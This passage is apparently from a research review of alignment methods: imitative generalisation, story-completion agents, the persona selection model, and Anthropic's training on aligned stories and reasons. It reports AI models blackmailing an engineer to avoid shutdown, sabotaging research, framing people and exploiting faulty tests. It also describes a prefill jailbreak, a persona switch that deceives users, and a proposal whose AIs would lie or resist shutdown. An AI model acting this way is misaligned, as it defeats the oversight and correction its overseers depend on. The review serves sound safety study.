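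Ngo also asked what the scheme adds over simply penalising a predictor when its explanations sound fishy. Barnes answered that the explanations a predictor gives may not be the real reasons for its predictions. Another reader's example helps show why this matters. In past battles, 50 soldiers beat 5, and 150 beat 15. One explanation is that the larger army wins. Another is that an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent, and that chance decides all other battles.

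A predictor rewarded for accuracy and plausibility could write down the first rule, that the larger army wins, while using the second, and still get full marks on both. It would then give each side even odds in a battle of 50 against 10, contradicting its own explanation. In imitative generalisation, people make predictions from the written explanation, so they would predict a victory for the 50.

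Finally, Ngo asked whether the scheme distinguishes a model that copes badly with new situations from one that pursues its own goals. Barnes answered that if developers can check any answer they like, they only have to worry about rare or probabilistic misbehaviour. That could still be a serious problem. If the final model misbehaves on one question in 100,000, checking 500 random answers has about a 0.5% chance of catching it. Developers can also sample only from the questions they have now, but a model might later be able to tell that time has passed or that nobody can retrain it.

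### Seeing only part of the guidance

In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving looks more closely at how to judge many claims together, with comments from the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. He assumes z is a network that produces statements on request, likely with a probability attached to each. Without those probabilities, one certainly false statement would reduce the prior of all of z to zero.

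Networks of this kind can represent statements as points in a continuous space, where a small step leads to a slightly different statement. Irving's example begins with several ways of saying that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf. After many small steps, it ends with the statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each statement has a probability of 0.9, the husky statements are all true with a probability of about 0.9, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the tomato statement lowers this to about 0.8.

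There is no point on the path where the statements stop being about huskies and start being about tomatoes, so people cannot divide them into unconnected groups of near-copies and multiply one probability per group. They also cannot assume that each statement depends on only a few others, because the network can produce a great many near-copies. Someone who treated a hundred near-copies as independent would calculate a joint probability of about 0.00003 instead of 0.9.

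People usually cope with long arguments by considering a few statements at a time, and Irving hopes something similar might work for z. His "n-way assumption" is that the joint probabilities of every group of n statements are enough to calculate the probability of the whole, though this can't be exactly true.

A judge who sees only two statements at a time cannot always tell a consistent set from a contradictory one. For example, three statements might describe a toss of two fair coins: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Any two of these are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is changed to "the coins differ", every pair still has a probability of 1/4, but all three can no longer be true together.

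Shah suggested an ordinary debate. One debater claims that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other replies that the second half's probability should be 10⁻¹¹. They keep splitting the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One of them then claims that this sentence has a probability of 0.99 because nothing else in z affects it.

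Irving thought this relied on the n-way assumption with n = 2, since the judge only ever considers one or two statements. Shah agreed that the final claim would need more debate, because it concerns everything else in z, but he expected the debaters could quote from z as they would from any large source. Irving had tried and failed to work out what such a debate would look like, and he took this as evidence that a suitable form of debate may not exist or may take work to find.

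A dishonest debater could also exploit a judge's limited view. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, only one of them true, and a debate has room to discuss ten. The debater claims a probability of 5% for each answer that comes up. The ten add up to 50%, which looks fine, but all 1,000 would add up to 5,000%. Irving calls this sort of strategy "lie via normalization". If imitative generalisation works, he argues, it must include a way of sampling from the whole set, noticing that the probabilities are too high and training the network to lower them.

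Contradictions can also arise between separate conversations. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. In the example, stimulus spending makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to price), and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it is not. An AI could recommend each policy in a different conversation and sound coherent both times. Hubinger suggests letting a debater point out that its opponent would have contradicted itself if asked another question. But if a contradiction is spread over so many statements that no short summary can convey it, people still won't see it.

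Shah worried that a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually find misleading arguments that exploit the gap between the n-way assumption and the truth. Developers might respond by having judges consider larger groups of statements as systems improve, or by arguing that a slightly wrong prior does no harm. Irving preferred to allow for the gap with a safety margin. He compared this to computer arithmetic, which has to round numbers. For some calculations, mathematicians can prove a limit on the error that rounding causes, and no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it.

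In imitative generalisation, the margin would have to be large enough to keep the search from choosing the wrong guidance. Suppose that seeing only parts of z never changes the judges' log prior by more than e, and that good guidance really scores Δ higher than bad guidance. In the worst case, the judges underrate the good guidance by e and overrate the bad guidance by e. The search is therefore sure to prefer the good guidance only if

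$$\Delta > 2e$$

In the husky example, where the lead is 8, any e below 4 would be safe. To find such a limit for a whole library, researchers would first have to understand how the n-way assumption fails. Irving would also have the system report uncertainty on questions it cannot resolve for its judges, and he was not sure the scheme would work at all.

### Guidance that misleads its judges

Judges who see only part of z will overrate some candidates. Because the search favours highly rated candidates, it will tend to find overrated guidance, even if nobody intends to deceive the judges.

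Suppose that the search comes across a version of the white-pixel rule that consists of forty short notes. One note says that bright areas low in a photo help to separate the dog from its background. Another says that this separation is a good guide to the type of coat. Each note is bland, and none mentions snow. A worker who follows all forty will answer "husky" whenever the lower half of the photo is mostly white. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

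| Guidance | Log prior with full understanding | Log prior from the judges | Fit to the labelled photos | Score in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like, fluffy dog | −10 | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| White pixels below, stated openly | −18 | −18 | −5 | −23 |
| White pixels below, in forty notes | −25 | −9 | −5 | −14 |

The forty notes come out 1 ahead of the plain description. If the judges had understood them fully, they would have been 15 behind.

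Nothing later in the scheme catches the mistake, because spot checks only compare the final model with workers who follow the same notes. Retraining the plausibility model doesn't help either, because it corrects errors in predicting the judges' ratings, and here the ratings themselves are wrong.

A longer search makes this worse. If the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the most overrated of 1,000 candidates will be scored about 6.5 too high on average, and the most overrated of a million about 9.7 too high. The second figure is larger than the gap of 8 between the sensible description and the openly stated white-pixel rule.

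A critic in a debate could show the judges how the forty notes work together, if the explanation is short enough to follow. The optimised prompts offer little evidence about this danger, because their scores did not include anyone's ratings of the prompts, so the search did not favour prompts that hid their exploits. A more direct test would include ratings in the score and measure whether the exploits became harder to spot.

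### Guidance without familiar concepts

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ARC concludes that in the worst case, imitative generalisation would not be enough even if developers could overcome its technical difficulties.

The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show, and developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to translate what the AI has worked out. But a reporter does just as well in training if it predicts what a person watching the video would say, like the medical model that reports what a doctor would say. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, this reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

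ARC approaches the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a situation in which it would fail. One strategy the builder proposes is imitative generalisation, in which people adopt whatever change to their model of the world best predicts the videos, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. They might then understand tricks that only the AI understood before, and could correctly label cases that involve them too.

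The breaker replies that the best model of the world may not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber. People could use it to predict every detail of the video and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was in the room. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch.

The human prior gives only limited protection, because enough data can outweigh it. Suppose people give an unfamiliar model a log prior 1,000 lower than a familiar one. If the unfamiliar model's log-probability for each video is only 0.001 higher on average, it will catch up after a million videos. ARC adds that a model could use the old words with different meanings, which is worse if people do not notice. For example, "the diamond is in the room" might come to mean only that the camera shows a diamond.

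People might still be able to make sense of an unfamiliar model. ARC compares this to being given the code for a simulation that we live in, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. The right match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once someone found it. But ARC could not describe a general method for recognising the right match. Without one, people would have a model that predicts well but no reliable way to train an honest reporter for it.

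ARC deliberately applies a demanding standard, rejecting a strategy as soon as it finds a plausible case in which the strategy fails. It accepts that language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case imitative generalisation could avoid this particular problem.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* also describes a role for the method in combination with other techniques. For example, developers could penalise a reporter for using a lot of computation, in the hope that looking up what the AI has worked out takes less computation than simulating a person. ARC describes ways a bad reporter might get round such penalties. However, it thinks better penalties might force a typical bad reporter to learn the honest translation as one component, alongside other tricks. It puts the chance of this below 50%.

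People could then use imitative generalisation to find whatever helps them score well under the penalties, including the honest translation. When they wanted real answers, they would use the translation without the tricks. ARC considers this kind of combination particularly promising for anyone who has to manage a powerful AI at short notice, but is unsure whether they could get imitative generalisation to work.

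## Framing an agent's task as a story to complete

Language models can already write as a character, so story completion doesn't need the search that imitative generalisation depends on, which nobody yet knows how to carry out. If a developer can get a model to write as a trustworthy character and connects that character's actions to real tools, the result is an agent.

### From prediction to action

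The agent's record so far is an unfinished story. The model continues it with the character's next thought and next step, software carries out the step, and the result goes into the text. An invented run for an agent that checks invoices might go like this:

1. The developer writes the opening: "Maya checks invoices for a building firm. She is careful, and asks a colleague before doing anything she can't undo. This morning she opened an invoice for £4,950 from Orrin Supplies."
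2. The model adds a thought: "That is just under the £5,000 limit for a second signature, and I don't know this supplier. Have we paid them before?"
3. The model adds an action: "Maya searched the payment records for Orrin Supplies."
4. The software runs this search on the firm's real records and adds the result: "There were no earlier payments."
5. The model continues: "Someone should confirm the order first. Maya put the invoice on hold and wrote to the site manager."
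6. The software places the hold and sends the message. When the manager replies, the reply becomes the next line of the story.

The software has to interrupt the model after each action, or the model would write the search result itself. If hₜ is the text before step t, then

$$th_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, th_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, th_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

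The model supplies the thought thₜ and the action aₜ, and the outside world supplies the result oₜ.

The opening doesn't settle exactly what sort of person Maya is. An ideal predictor would average over every character c who fits the text:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_c P(c \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, c)$$

Suppose there is a 98% chance that Maya is honest and a 2% chance that she takes bribes. An honest Maya approves a suspicious invoice by mistake 1% of the time, and a corrupt one approves it 80% of the time. The model approves the first suspicious invoice in about 2.6% of runs. But once an approval is in the text, the chance that Maya is corrupt rises to 62%, and the model approves the next suspicious invoice half the time.

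Real models behave similarly. Marks and colleagues note that people often get round a chatbot's refusal by starting its answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'm happy to help you", because helping is then the consistent way to continue. A developer could therefore remove bad steps from the record, or have Maya notice and correct them, so that the text still describes a careful person.

### The persona selection model

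Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the persona selection model, which addresses how well this picture fits finished AI assistants. It treats the Assistant as one of the language model's characters and predicts that when post-training rewards a response, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would have given it. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is new.

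Part of their evidence comes from odd side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to talk about harming people. A person who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence of a malicious character. Nearly identical examples don't have this effect when the user asks for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on descriptions of an assistant named Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

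Assistants also sometimes behave as though they had human bodies. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why training would have rewarded this, but a human shopkeeper might well say it.

Researchers studying GPT-4o's internal activity found a pattern that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so this type of evidence may favour their account too much.

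The main open question is whether any of the system's goals come from outside the Assistant's character. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles a computer's operating system, and all the goals belong to the characters that run on it. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

Their example of switching is a model that must deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It can write as Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, or as Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. If it answers as Alice but switches to Bob when asked about those Olympics, it deceives the user even though neither character lies. A developer who checked only whether each character was honest would miss this deception.

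The evidence for a hidden agent with constant aims is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. That is some evidence against such an agent. But they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and a harmful one it dislikes. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So post-training had changed the model's predictions about the world outside the Assistant's lines.

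Marks and colleagues don't know whether models treat a chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's lines. This matters a good deal for story completion because, in the second case, decent thoughts in the text would be weaker evidence of why Maya acted. The researchers also expect that much more RL could give models goals that belong to no character, though they did not find that their account became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

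### Choosing the character with a prompt

The easiest way to control the story is to write its opening. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what it would take to use a predictor safely in this way. It treats a language model as a model of the world based only on data from "cameras", which for text means whatever process collected the training data. Prompting the model amounts to asking what would come next if the prompt had appeared in that data.

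To predict how a text continues, the model has to infer circumstances that the text doesn't state. If the text reports that someone dug up treasure in Toronto, the treasure was probably already there the day before. A developer can use this by giving the model a text about a researcher who is starting a project and asking for the report she writes a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out roughly what she would have done during that year.

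This is attractive because a pure predictor does not try to influence what happens. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can, and never chooses one to make later outcomes easier to predict. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a computer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

However, a prompt can only add observations to the story, not make them true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the words "New York Times" at the top of an article are weaker evidence that the newspaper published it than finding the article on the newspaper's website, and that even a web address in the data could be false. Similarly, the sentence "Maya is careful" shows only that someone wrote it. The writer might be a colleague who knows her well, or a novelist who later reveals that she is careless.

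Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, gives a more awkward example in *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents*. Truly selfless people are rare, and people who act selfless to gain status are more common, so a prompt that describes a character as selfless may produce a pretender. Adding "truly" hardly helps, since people say that about successful pretenders too. He suggests describing costly good deeds that the character did in secret, expecting no reward.

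Written reasoning needs the same care at every step. If Maya's thoughts run to twenty pages, Hubinger and colleagues would want to know what sort of reasoner the model was predicting throughout, since a trustworthy opening does not guarantee that the rest can be trusted. They count fine-tuning, including RL with a KL penalty, as another way to set the conditions of the story. The penalty discourages changes that move the model's probabilities away from those of the original model. They are less sure that a model is still best understood as a predictor after RL.

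### Writing the character into the training text

Researchers used stories to teach agents before language models could continue stories well. In 2016, the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed turning stories into a reward signal. In their example, an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. If the agent is rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly, it may steal the medicine. Stories about ordinary visits to a pharmacy show people queuing and paying, so the agent is rewarded for taking similar steps. This is RL rather than imitation, because the stories only help to define the reward and the agent looks for the behaviour that maximises it.

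Dearnaley (2024), in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, would put the stories into the base model's training text from the start, using artificial text in which AIs always behave well. He argues that post-training makes bad behaviour less likely without removing the ability, so a suitable prompt can bring the behaviour back. The title refers to an essay by Rich Sutton, which observes that simple methods with more data and computation have usually beaten clever engineering.

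The simplest version would include only characters who care about everyone's well-being. Dearnaley rejects this, because the model would know nothing about real people and might be badly disappointed when it met them. His actual proposal has two kinds of character:

- Humans have their normal range of motives, including selfish and criminal ones. Whenever they behave badly, an AI narrator comments on it.
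- AIs are motivated only by the collective well-being of humanity. Special markers surround everything an AI says, thinks or does, and a second pair of markers surrounds any human whom an AI quotes.

When someone uses the model, the software starts the text inside an AI passage and stops generating if the output starts to leave that passage. The model can still predict a mugger's next words, for example, but only as a quotation that the AI introduces, comments on and cuts short if it becomes dangerous.

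Dearnaley estimates that a very capable model might need a quadrillion tokens of such text, or about ten billion books. At $10,000 a book, human authors would cost $100 trillion. He would have a model write and check most of it, in about ten passes with a quarter of the work spent on writing. At the 2024 prices he uses, this comes to

$$10 \times 10^{15} \times \frac{0.25 \times \$7.50 + 0.75 \times \$2.50}{10^6} \approx \$38 \text{ billion}$$

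He compares this with an estimated $100 billion for the training run. The sum depends on guesses about future models, but it explains why the plan relies on machine-written text.

Adding a smaller amount of text would be much cheaper. In his earlier essay, Dearnaley asked for fiction about AIs that are good role models, since most famous fictional AIs are not, and suggested that it could be a small part of the training text. Marks and colleagues also favour adding stories about admirable AIs, especially to show traits that human characters seldom need, such as being comfortable with being switched off. Researchers have since measured the effects of this kind of training.

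A reader objected that people who write such a dataset, with or without AI help, will make systematic mistakes. Such mistakes would also undermine one of Dearnaley's safeguards, having several copies of the model check one another, because copies that learned the same mistake from the same text will make it together. If three copies instead acted on selfish motives independently, each 1% of the time, at least two would do so together only about 0.03% of the time.

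Dearnaley accepted this but replied that every method relying on human judgement has the same problem, and that the first model only has to be good enough to want a better successor and help people find its flaws. The reader answered that a model which had learned the mistakes as truth is less likely than usual to help find them. This seems right for mistakes about what is good, although such a model could still notice contradictions and careless writing.

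The proposal also produces a less familiar character than Maya. Dearnaley's AIs would lie or use force if they judged that best for humanity overall, and anyone who wanted to shut one down would first have to convince it. He regards both as advantages. A developer who wanted an agent that always tells its user the truth and stops when asked could use the same method but would have to write different stories.

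### Answers that nobody has written

A model can learn to do work like Maya's from the many people who already do it. The approach is harder to apply when developers want the character to do something no person has done, such as working out how to align a superintelligent AI.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, considers human imitation the best of the simple ideas for alignment, but thinks it works mainly when people have almost solved the problem themselves. Suppose someone asks a model for a Wentworth article from 2050. If the model stays close to its training data, the article will contain little new. If it generalises very well and predicts that AI will take over before 2050, it will write what a hostile AI would publish under his name. He doesn't know whether there is enough room between these two failures for the method to be useful.

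Setting the story in a safer world does not easily solve this. All the training text comes from our world, so Wentworth expects a prompt about a peaceful research institute to produce what someone in our world would imagine the institute writing. Fiction set in other worlds has the same limitation because people in our world wrote it.

One suggested way to avoid this is to describe many events that are each ordinary on their own, such as weather that affects turnout in a few elections and leads to strict regulation of AI. The model might then predict a world without a hostile AI, but such a convenient pattern might also lead it to infer that an AI is controlling the weather. A more modest suggestion is to have the imagined researcher live through the same short period repeatedly, each time with her notes from the previous attempts. The story then stays close to the present, and people could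 occasionally check the predictions against the real researcher. Wentworth would start with dates in the near future and look for warnings in the results before going further.

Hubinger and colleagues treat the prediction of other AI systems' output as a potentially fatal problem, and their main remedy is to choose conditions that make the model predict humans. Asking for better work can defeat that remedy. Suppose that a model gives a 0.1% chance that a hostile AI wrote a certain kind of report. The other numbers are also invented:

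| What the prompt asks for | Chance that a human's report is this good | Chance that the AI's report is this good | Resulting chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent report | 50% | 90% | 0.2% |
| A report better than almost any person could write | 0.0001% | 10% | 99% |

An agent's own successes could have a similar effect. If Maya's record shows her solving in an hour problems that would take a team of people years, it becomes less plausible that she is a person. The model may then continue the story as one about an AI, and what it has read about AIs will strongly affect what it writes.

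### The dangerous machine of fiction

Some of the agent's training text will be about AIs that take over the world. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a model identifies itself with one of these AIs, Clippy. The model is trying to maximise a reward, and Clippy's plans would earn it an enormous one.

If a reward-maximising AI gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is Clippy, and Clippy's plan would earn a billion times the usual reward, the plan's expected reward is a thousand times that of ordinary work, so the AI has reason to follow it. A pure predictor with the same belief would continue as Clippy in only about one in a million runs, because it doesn't weight its predictions by reward.

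Cohen and Hutter respond to a version of this scenario for imitators. A human author can write that a superintelligent AI took over the world, but can't write a plan that would work, so a good imitation of that author can't write one either. This argument is persuasive about superhuman schemes but less so about ordinary harm, because an agent connected to a firm's accounts could do real damage by following a fairly crude plan from a thriller.

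A mild version of the confusion does happen. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, and think the model filled in a likely secret for an AI character. The example shows how strongly a few words can determine what kind of story an agent is in. It does not show that the model had such a goal in normal use, because the unusual opening strongly implied that it had a secret.

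A story may turn out badly even if its main character starts out good. Marks and colleagues give the example of a plot like that of *Breaking Bad*, in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not be planning this, so checking its intentions would miss the danger. Dearnaley adds that a capable model may also simulate the author behind a fictional character, in which case the author's motives matter too.

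His guidelines for role-model fiction are meant to prevent such plots. In these stories, the AI never malfunctions or rebels, never turns out to have been selfish all along, and never faces a corrupted AI as an enemy. He admits that this makes for rather boring characters, but a boring story suits a task such as checking a firm's invoices.

### Characters more capable than any person

Developers may still want a character far more capable than any real person. Bostock (2026) argues in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that persona selection will fail in that case, even if the theory is roughly true. No real superintelligent AI appears in the training text, so the model would have to extrapolate from a kind assistant to a kind superintelligence.

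Bostock illustrates the present situation with a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. If the robot has a friendly character, it is less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and it will reject the idea if it does. A superintelligence would face choices that involve concepts nobody has yet, so people have written nothing about what a friendly character would do in those situations.

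People also meet new situations, but Bostock expects them to extend their values differently from a model trained with large-scale RL. A person adjusts her goals as her understanding grows and tries to keep them consistent. RL would change the model by rewarding it for solving programming and mathematics problems. Bostock admits to having only a partial theory of how people form values, but argues that two processes this different are unlikely to arrive at the same values by chance.

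One reader pointed out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either, so the comparison should be with a specific method of human enhancement, which might also damage people's values. Another expected the traits that developers reinforce to persist as the model improves, since it will not suddenly start predicting a different character when it becomes superintelligent. This reader worried more about a character that only pretends to care about people and stops once it has enough power. That fault would be there from the start, so developers would have some chance of finding it while the model is still weak.

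Dearnaley's earlier essay proposes a more gradual approach. He doubts that a model trained only on human text would become superintelligent by itself, because it would learn to imitate people extremely well. Developers would have to create new training text in stages, each slightly more intelligent than the last. They could add role-model fiction at every stage, so the model would never have to extrapolate very far at once. But small errors could accumulate over many stages, and in the later ones people might no longer be able to judge whether a character's behaviour was good.

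The most practical reply is to aim only for human-level AI safety researchers, which are characters that the training text does contain. Developers could run many copies of them to work on the harder problem. Bostock's argument barely applies to such a system as long as its abilities stay near human level. Wentworth's question would still apply, however, because these researchers would need to find answers that nobody has yet written down.

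## Tests of training on aligned stories and reasons

Anthropic has tried some of these ideas on its own models. In 2025 it reported that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the company's search for training that would prevent this. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models, all of which had finished pre-training before the dilemmas became public.

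Their main tests are three honeypots, invented situations in which an agent could get what it wants by doing something plainly wrong:

- The agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, is about to wipe it. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.
- The agent has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research.
- The agent can frame someone for a crime.

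*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) similarly tests whether an agent will frame someone. An AI trading assistant learns that the firm's board will expand the assistant's role if one more human portfolio manager is found to have broken securities rules, and the assistant can fabricate the violation. In all of these tests, the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes the misaligned action that the test makes tempting.

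Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 failed because nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In their view, when it was given an agent's task, it fell back on its pre-training, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued as an AI in such a story might. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This fits the persona selection model, since a new name changes only who the story is about. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

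### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first tried training on situations like the tests. They had Claude invent tens of thousands of honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not misbehave, and used them for SFT. The average misalignment rate on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Using the model that scored responses for Claude's RL to choose the transcripts worked even less well.

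They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. The agents in the new transcripts also refused the bait, but they put more effort into explaining why. The best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts lowered it to about 1%. The researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

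Two of the published transcripts illustrate the contrast. Without the instruction, an agent that diagnoses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks, but most of its reasoning is about how to achieve its goals. With the instruction, an agent with a chance to alter performance data notes that this would be falsification, decides that the metric is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. A bare refusal could come from a principled character or from one that was busy with something else, so including the reasons gives the model more information about the character.

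Low scores on the honeypots were a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on situations similar to the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such situations before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who trains on situations close to the test may therefore lose the ability to detect misalignment that is still present.

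### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset put the user, rather than the AI, in the dilemma. In one example, attacks on a power grid now move faster than the analysts, so a security architect asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, says managers and perhaps regulators should take part in the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude has no tools and no interests of its own at stake.

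A model trained on three million tokens of this advice did as well on the honeypots as one trained on 85 million tokens of honeypot-like transcripts. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
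| Refusals with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with better reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

The final rewriting relies on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think, behave and weigh its priorities. Claude first drafts a user's question and revises it, then drafts a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply. Leaving out the revision of the question raised the rate to only 2%, within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting lost nearly all of the benefit, even though Claude had already been told to follow the constitution when drafting. Apparently the advice has to be very good to achieve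 much.

After this training, a model in the blackmail test listed five options. It rejected blackmail as manipulative, noted that the chief executive had approved the wipe, and concluded that it should comply. This looks like the conscientious reasoning that both families of proposals aim to produce, but the experiment does not establish that the reasoning caused the decision. The researchers had turned off the chain of thought for all of these datasets, and by "reasons" they mean the explanations a model gives to its user. They did not test whether editing an explanation would change the action, as one could with the invoice agent.

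The explanations also came from Claude. People contributed the constitution and the instructions, but Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice. The results are good evidence that a model learns more from well-explained choices than from choices without explanations. They don't show whether reasoning collected from people would have the same effect, and the example of Du and colleagues' volunteers suggests it may not.

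### Stories about admirable AIs

Dearnaley recommended adding stories about good AIs to the training text, as did Marks and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pre-training text. They gave a model the constitution and asked it to write fiction about a superintelligent AI that embodies that document. They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. In tests that tempted models to misbehave, the resulting model did so significantly less often than one that had only the chat training, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

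A much larger collection combined stories with documents about the constitution written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The best version reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture, of more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. These starting rates are much higher than the earlier 22% partly because that figure averages three tests of a finished assistant, whereas these models had only a little chat training.

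The researchers also wrote roughly 12,000 stories whose narration shows a character's inner life, such as how it handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding them to the other documents reduced the rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

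This is the closest published test of story completion, but its main character is an AI, often one more capable than any person, rather than a human like Maya, the careful invoice checker. A model generated this character from a company's description. The stories' success supports the idea that fiction can change which character an agent writes as, but gives much less support to the hope that the character will be safe because real people reason like it.

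### Documents or conversations

To compare the two formats, Kutasov and colleagues turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the conversations, and produced fewer false details about it. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

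The researchers think this is because a base model has learned most of its facts from documents, while conversations mainly teach it how to use what it knows. If an assistant in a training conversation recites unfamiliar facts, the model might learn that assistants make things up about that topic. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

A model might also learn to recite the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that training did more than make them memorise it. But these models had generally been trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn a character well without fully answering as that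 character.

The advice experiment shows that chat data can still shape character. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, report that chat fine-tuning gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. Jose and Stastny cite work by Khursheed and colleagues in which adding documents to chat training on a constitution did not improve alignment. Documents therefore seem better than chat data for teaching what the constitution contains, but the evidence that they produce better conduct is mixed.

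### What reinforcement learning leaves intact

Any benefit of this training also has to last through RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general chat and agent training. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution. Of those three, one was further trained on high-quality conversations about avoiding harm, and another on high-quality conversations about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with RL on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The advantage of the constitutional training persisted, and the researchers conclude that it combined with RL to produce a better final model.

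They chose the RL tasks most likely to reduce misalignment, so the test conditions were favourable. They say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Adding tool descriptions to harmlessness tasks that didn't need them, together with more varied system prompts, also made the honeypot scores improve somewhat faster. Claude Opus 4.5, which never showed the misaligned behaviour in the agentic misalignment tests, had all of these kinds of training, so nobody can attribute its score to stories or reasons alone.

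Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 56,000 documents that present exploiting faulty tests as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They then used RL to teach it to exploit faulty tests on coding problems, hoping that the documents would keep this habit from making the model worse in other ways. The model described such exploits favourably and defended this view when challenged. After RL, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned the same exploits without the documents.

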